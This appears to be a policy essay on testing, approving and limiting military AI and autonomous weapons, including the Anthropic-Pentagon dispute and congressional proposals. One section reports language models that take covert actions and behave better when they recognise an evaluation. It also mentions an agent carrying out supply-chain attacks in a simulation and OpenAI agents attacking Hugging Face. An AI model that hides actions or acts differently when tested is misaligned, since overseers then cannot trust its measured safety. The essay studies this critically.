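A weapon that learns during a mission changes faster than anyone can test it. Lundgren and Wood write that such systems almost certainly cannot undergo the testing and verification required before they are fielded. A force can avoid much of this difficulty if the weapon only collects data during missions and engineers at home use that data to train a new version, which they then submit for testing.

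#### Systems that interact

Two systems can each pass their own tests but still fail when used together. Suppose a reconnaissance program tentatively marks a lorry as a missile launcher, and a second program stores the mark as a "reported launcher". The first program later finds that report, treats it as confirmation and raises its confidence. Neither program has broken a requirement, but a single guess now appears to come from two sources.

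Ten connected systems form 45 pairs and 30 form 435, not counting larger groups. No programme can test every combination thoroughly. A programme can limit the connections, label the source of each piece of information, and test the groups that will operate together. Those tests should include an ally's systems if they will share the same airspace.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a radar seeker, a language model can sometimes infer from the wording of a task, or from an oddly tidy computer network, that it is being tested, and then behave better than it otherwise would.

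In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

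This good result is harder to interpret because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to make the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made the models less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the evaluation, but how much is uncertain.

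Models' ability to recognise tests was still a problem in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, reports that Apollo briefly tested an early version and found no new serious misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. AISI had a similar doubt about the simulation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, but that model misbehaved anyway, so recognising a test does not guarantee good conduct.

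This can mislead an approver. For example, suppose a military agent exceeds its limits in 0.4% of tasks that it recognises as tests and in 4% of all others. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.76%, but the rate in service will be more than five times as high. Running 30,000 more tests of the same kind would make the 0.76% estimate more precise, but would not reveal the higher rate in service.

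Testers can make an exercise harder to recognise by building it from records of real missions. They can also run the agent on live data without connecting it to anything it could affect, then compare its proposals with what the staff did. Adding and removing signs of a test helps to measure how much those signs affect the agent's behaviour. None of these methods is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The agent's permissions should therefore be narrow enough to contain the damage if it behaves worse in service than in the tests.

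### How Pentagon projects follow the guidelines

The Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets should lead projects to do much of this work, and a 2022 plan sets out 64 lines of effort for implementing the tenets. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the department also intended responsible AI to speed up adoption, because troops are quicker to use systems they trust.

The auditors surveyed ten officials, each representing a different part of the department, about one AI use each, such as automatic target recognition. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that no requirements matched the tenets in those four cases. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know.

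Six project teams had identified risks in operational use, and four had not. The four are arguably the greater concern, because a team that has looked carefully at automatic targeting should find some risks. But some projects were at an early stage, and their teams may not have assessed the risks yet.

The auditors also found that all ten had taken at least one step towards governing their project, and that nine had established, or begun to establish, oversight bodies in their guidance. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort remained unfinished in April 2026. The council through which officials share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they had faced difficulties in that period that collaboration might have eased.

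Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned summary of the audit, reports an Air Force complaint that companies' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A tester who does not know what a model was trained on cannot tell whether a test image is new to it. The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place.

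The survey covered only ten of at least 378 AI uses. It ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth, in his January 2026 strategy, told the department to move faster, so the answers don't show how that strategy affected testing, though auditors updated the case descriptions until March.

The GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage in its responsible-AI division. The department agreed to both by email. KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication. The second promise is doubtful because officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. Even if the department keeps both promises, someone will still need to rewrite the four projects' requirements.

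### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for systems that detect, jam or shoot down drones. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, reprints the department's press release, which sets out these terms.

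The memo also tells officials to reuse approvals and test results from other parts of the government, according to ExecutiveGov. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while longer-term paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If an authority does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

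Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected version, dated 5 November, mainly changed which lawyers handle completed reviews. The corrected version also tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

#### The case for speed

A base without a working defence remains exposed while it waits for approval. Drones and their software change quickly, so a jammer that takes a year to approve may arrive after its targets have switched to another frequency. Repeating the same review at five bases also occupies experts who could be examining something new. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments. This could let a reviewer in one service learn from a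 fault that another service found.

The decision to review a system further should account for the harm that delay would cause. Suppose drone attacks would kill two people a month at an undefended base, and a new gun would prevent half of those deaths. A six-month review would then delay the gun long enough for six more people to die. If the review had a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people in an airliner, it would save three lives on average, and the force should field the gun sooner. At a 30% chance, the review would save nine lives on average, and the force should wait for it. At 20%, the review would save as many lives on average as the delay would lose.

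Hegseth said more broadly in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a passive sensor on a remote base but false of an automatic gun beside an airport. Comparing the two risks requires figures for the particular system and place.

#### The risk

Many systems the memo covers avoid the senior review in Directive 3000.09, because they are either jammers that cause no physical damage or supervised defences against objects. Legal and safety reviews are therefore among the main independent checks left. The memo applies to bases inside the United States, where nearly every aircraft is harmless, just as nearly every aircraft over Iraq was on the Patriot crews' side.

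Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to review a complete file, so the danger depends on who decides that the file is complete. The limit does little harm if the lawyer can ask for the false-alarm rate near an airport before the ten days begin. But if the programme office can declare the file complete without that figure, the lawyer will have to guess or refuse. A refusal needs a signed explanation, and ExecutiveGov's account mentions no such requirement for an approval, so a reviewer with doubts may find it easier to approve.

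The phrase "material change" needs an equally careful definition. A new warhead clearly qualifies, but a retrained recognition program might be mistaken for a routine update because the hardware stays the same. The enemy can also make an old review obsolete even if the weapon is unchanged, for instance by flying drones that resemble a popular civilian model. Directive 3000.09 treats a substantial change in expected countermeasures or surroundings as a possible reason for a new review, and reviewers should read "material change" at least as broadly.

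The memo leaves the rules on using counter-drone weapons unchanged and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. Its interim approvals could improve safety if each one covers a few sites, is used to collect failure data and expires automatically. If officials renewed an interim approval without reading the data, it would in effect become a permanent approval based on less evidence.

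### What to ask for before signing

An approver rarely has time to repeat the tests but can ask for documents that are hard to produce if the work was poor.

| Ask to see | Send the file back if |
|---|---|
| The highest acceptable rate of unintended engagements, with the name of the person who chose it | The programme promises only that the risk is "low". |
| Every trial, including failures and cancelled runs, with the software version for each | The version up for approval has flown only the last few trials. |
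| Results for each important condition, starting with the worst | One average covers deserts, towns, snow and jamming. |
| A comparison between simulated and real flights | Nobody has checked the simulator against the actual weapon. |
| The report of the team that tried to break the weapon, including how long it had and what it knew | The designers chose all the attacks themselves. |
| A list of the systems that will exchange data with the weapon, and the combinations that testers tried | Testers examined the weapon only on its own. |
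| For a language-model agent, its conduct with and without signs of a test | The only evidence comes from exercises that the agent identified as tests. |
| The legal review, with the test results that the lawyers used | The lawyers signed before those results existed. |
| The name of the person who will monitor the weapon and can suspend it, and the events that require suspension | Suspension would need the agreement of the commander who wants to use it. |

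An approver who gets only some of this can still approve a narrower use than the programme requested. If 300 trials without a failure show that the drone's failure rate is below 1%, 50 flights in the same conditions would cause at most 0.5 unintended engagements on average. The approver could allow those 50 flights over open sea, for 90 days, with the current software, and require an independent damage assessment after each attack. The programme would then have to return with the results before flying the drone over a town.

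## Who can loosen or remove the limits

An approver may confine the imaginary radar-hunting drone to 50 flights over open sea, but another official can later lift that restriction without changing anything in the drone. A safeguard lasts only as long as the people who can change it leave it in place. In the American system, these are the main ones:

| Who | What they can change | What holds them back |
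|---|---|---|
| Commander | The zone, time limit and settings for each mission, and how long reviewers spend on each target | Superiors must approve looser rules of engagement, and a court may later try the commander for a war crime. |
| President and defence department | Directives, contract terms, and the number of people who test weapons and review targets | They cannot repeal a statute on their own. |
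| Supplier | What a model refuses to do, the terms of use, and whether to sell it at all | The customer can buy from somebody else. |
| Legislature | The law, and the money for weapons and for testing them | It relies on the department for information, and both houses must agree. |
| Court | Whether an official's order stands | It can act only when somebody sues, usually after the event. |

Some people can loosen a safeguard without changing its wording. If a force still requires a person to review every target but reassigns half its reviewers, those who remain have half as much time for each target.

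### The "any lawful use" memo

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that requires the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the subsection containing this requirement, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under such a provision, a supplier cannot forbid any use that the law allows. For example, no treaty or American statute requires a person to approve each attack, so a supplier could not insist on that approval.

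Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said the memo had also "apparently removed" the department's own requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bloomberg, however, reported in June that the requirement was still in effect.

The texts support Bloomberg. The requirement is in Directive 3000.09, and the "any lawful use" instruction concerns contracts with suppliers. In the summer, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) still described the requirement as established in the directive, which it said was last updated in January 2023. But Human Rights Watch had reason to worry. Before the memo, a supplier could demand more human control than the directive required. The memo left the directive as the main protection, and the president has since ordered the department to rewrite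 it.

### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

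Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not permanently rule out autonomous weapons. Transformer reported that he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable and to help it move to another supplier.

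The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The next secretary could decide otherwise and would still hold the contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

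Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon negotiator whose memo had justified the designation, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on their draft contract.

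### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
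| On free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it. | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its terms. |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the first statute applies to covert acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open position on a contract. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued that a future version might arrive already tampered with. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

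In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, it upheld the designation under the broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

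Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly states and enforces its limits does not create the kind of danger the statute covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because the statutes define the risk differently. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

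#### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders must know in advance what their tools will do. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary on the ruling, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. If an officer needs a summary of an intercepted plan to attack a base, a refusal could get people there killed. Michael also said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time when it needed an exception. A crew with only a minute to identify a missile would not have time to call.

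The democratic argument against company control is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails and can limit its use without trying to run the customer's operations, as a crane maker does by setting a maximum load. The Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions without recording a supply-chain concern, and had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It could have bought from another supplier. It could also check for unwanted refusals itself, because it and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it.

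Those tests might miss a well-hidden change, so the majority's fear has some basis. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model that users cannot inspect internally. The need for predictable tools is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but not to order unrelated companies to abandon Anthropic. Penalising a supplier for limits it has disclosed could also discourage others from disclosing theirs, which would make their models harder to predict.

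A supplier's terms are not a strong safeguard. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions. It relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow them, which the Pentagon wanted to withdraw. A refusal that Anthropic trains into the model is harder for the customer to ignore, but it no longer applies once the customer switches to another model.

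### OpenAI's cloud-only condition

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch, but also published limits. Under these limits, the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval. OpenAI would keep its models on cloud servers and would not supply them for "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone.

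The cloud condition does keep OpenAI's models from running inside a missile, where a model could keep choosing targets after the enemy had cut every link, and nobody could recall it. A model in a data centre loses contact with the missile when the link fails. OpenAI also says it can run and update programs, called classifiers, that check how customers use a model. That could let it see more of that use than Anthropic could.

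But the condition restricts only where the model runs, not what it contributes to an attack. Suppose an OpenAI model in the cloud ranks 200 buildings overnight and sends the first 20 to a group of drones, each of which finds its building with its own small recognition program. The OpenAI model has then selected the drones' targets without running on any of them. Transformer notes that drones in Ukraine already divide the work similarly, with a cheap onboard computer making split-second judgements and the cloud doing much of the rest.

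A cloud model could steer a drone for as long as the link held. A drone flying at 40 metres a second travels only 20 metres during a half-second delay, which matters little when the target is a warehouse. The separate promise about autonomous weapons might forbid this, but it is unclear whether ranking targets counts as "directing" the drones.

The promise about human approval applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the promise currently adds little. If the department loosened the directive, OpenAI's limit would loosen too, without any change to the contract.

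It is also doubtful that OpenAI could enforce its limits. A person with knowledge of the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether anyone had reviewed a target before a strike, and that OpenAI could not use them to block an action the government considered legal. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was a competitor who had just lost the business. The full contract has not been made public, so outsiders cannot check how much authority OpenAI kept. Sam Altman, its chief executive, reportedly told employees that the company does not get to make operational decisions.

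### What Congress has proposed

A statute is harder to undo than a memo because a single official cannot rewrite it. If Congress prohibits a use, the "any lawful use" clause no longer permits it, and the prohibition applies whichever company supplies the model.

The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill from Democratic Senator Kelly, would require the Pentagon to design autonomous weapons and military AI so that commanders can understand them, intervene and comply with the law. The director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon able to attack without human supervision before the Pentagon fielded it. As part of that review, an independent team would try to fool the weapon under jamming and other enemy interference. Testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update.

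The bill would also create a central record of accidents and near misses, including cases in which software selected the wrong target but nobody fired. Such cases reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal, and a permanent office would work to reduce civilian harm.

The bill's weak point is its qualifications. Its design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and its duties on supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a missile with no radio receiver and then argue that a recall order was not appropriate to its design. The bill defines force as kinetic, so a cyberattack that shut down a hospital's power would fall outside its central duty. The bill also gives more work to a testing office whose staff Hegseth had already cut by roughly half, and Liang reports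 that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its version of the 2027 defence authorisation act, which it approved on 10 June. The committee's text would:

- write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law;
- require means of supervising a weapon, stopping it and taking manual control;
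- require records of how it selected targets;
- create an incident record like the one in Kelly's bill;
- forbid the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but the committee's text would not. The text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of military AI. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would have the department update its directive and consider many of the same issues.

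A final act would determine which of these provisions survive. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong provisions. Unless such provisions become law, the department can change most of its internal safeguards on its own authority.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command would add another powerful body to those that can set or loosen limits. The command is still a proposal, and a path to creating it is due by 1 October 2027. According to the National Law Review, the office preparing it already recommends where the armed forces should invest in autonomy, develops a faster way of buying it and helps set the services' priorities. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’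 of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

The president could create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, so senators could ask how that officer would treat the safeguards. The wider budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate committee's bill proposes a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with somewhat weaker powers to buy equipment.

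A single command could improve safety by training all the operators and collecting all the failure reports. Today, if one service discovers that a drone mistakes ambulances for lorries, another may keep flying the same model. A single command could ground it everywhere. But the Senate version would also give the command authority over operational tests, so an organisation judged by how many autonomous weapons it fields would help decide whether they were ready. The independent testing office should keep the power to stop them from being fielded.

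### The argument from rivalry

Supporters of looser limits often argue that a side that limits its weapons will lose to one that does not. If only one side waits for a person to approve each shot, the other fires first. Each state then has a reason to remove its limits, even if both would be safer keeping them. Transformer compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by abandoning restraint whatever the other does. It cites an estimate that the world spent almost $18 billion on autonomous weapons in 2025.

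#### What rivals are known to do

The argument relies on incomplete evidence about rivals. Russia rejects binding international rules and has fielded the V2U, but most of what outsiders know about that weapon comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

China trains its own autonomous drones and robots. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would not cover a drone with a working off switch. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement doesn't show how much control Chinese officers have over conventional weapons.

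Ukraine uses drones that can finish an attack by themselves after a person has picked the target. Transformer reports that people remain involved somewhere in the process, often because of hardware limits but sometimes only because the software is designed to require it. An update could remove that requirement overnight. These drones are still less accurate than skilled pilots, so Ukraine has a military reason to keep the pilots.

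#### Where the argument fails

The prisoner's dilemma applies only if removing a limit makes the weapon more useful to its owner, and many limits do the opposite. Suppose an unchecked system carries out 1,000 attacks a day, and 70% hit a real military target. A system that checks each target manages only 800 attacks, but 90% of them succeed:

- Unchecked: 1,000 × 0.70 = 700 useful hits and 300 wasted weapons
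- Checked: 800 × 0.90 = 720 useful hits and 80 wasted weapons

The slower system destroys more of the enemy with fewer weapons. Some of the faster system's 300 misses will also kill civilians or its own troops. If checking raised the slower system's success rate only to 85%, it would make 680 hits, fewer than the faster system. Rivalry is therefore a reason to measure how each check affects combat results rather than assume that every check helps the enemy.

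Some safeguards are just as useful to a force when its enemy has none, and the clearest case is safeguards against fratricide. In the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot crews who lacked working identification equipment and good communications killed three allied airmen. Those safeguards would have been just as useful if the Iraqi army had none of its own. Authenticated orders and secure software updates are also useful whatever the enemy does, because they protect a force from that enemy.

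Losing control of an AI system also harms the side using it. OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only six days after the main attack had ended. A general who removed the monitors from a cyber agent to keep up with a rival might learn just as late that the agent had shut down an ally's air defences. If both sides automated their responses to attacks, one false alarm could start an exchange of fire before either government understood what had happened.

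Reciprocity gives each side another reason for restraint. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other's troops, partly because each feared retaliation. Reciprocity works less well for software, because an enemy can't see a drone's settings the way it can see a gas cloud. It can still work when the enemy can see how the drones behave. If soldiers see drones killing people who raise their hands, they have little reason to surrender and will probably fight on.

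#### Where it is right

Some limits help an enemy who ignores them. A jammer can easily defeat a drone that disarms after ten minutes without contact, while an enemy drone without that limit keeps operating. A rule against autonomous attacks on people could let an infantry assault through if jamming kept operators from approving shots. A government that denies these disadvantages will not persuade its own soldiers to accept the limits.

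Better engineering can reduce the pressure to remove human control. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that pilots control through a long trailing optical fibre. Radio jamming cannot interrupt this link, so a pilot can keep control until impact, though the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

If a limit still puts the force at a disadvantage, whether it can be loosened depends on the kind of limit. A commander can reasonably change a self-imposed rule, such as sparing a lawful target to avoid upsetting a neighbouring country, when the enemy becomes more dangerous. The ban on attacking civilians must stay in place because the law requires a force to obey it even when the enemy does not.
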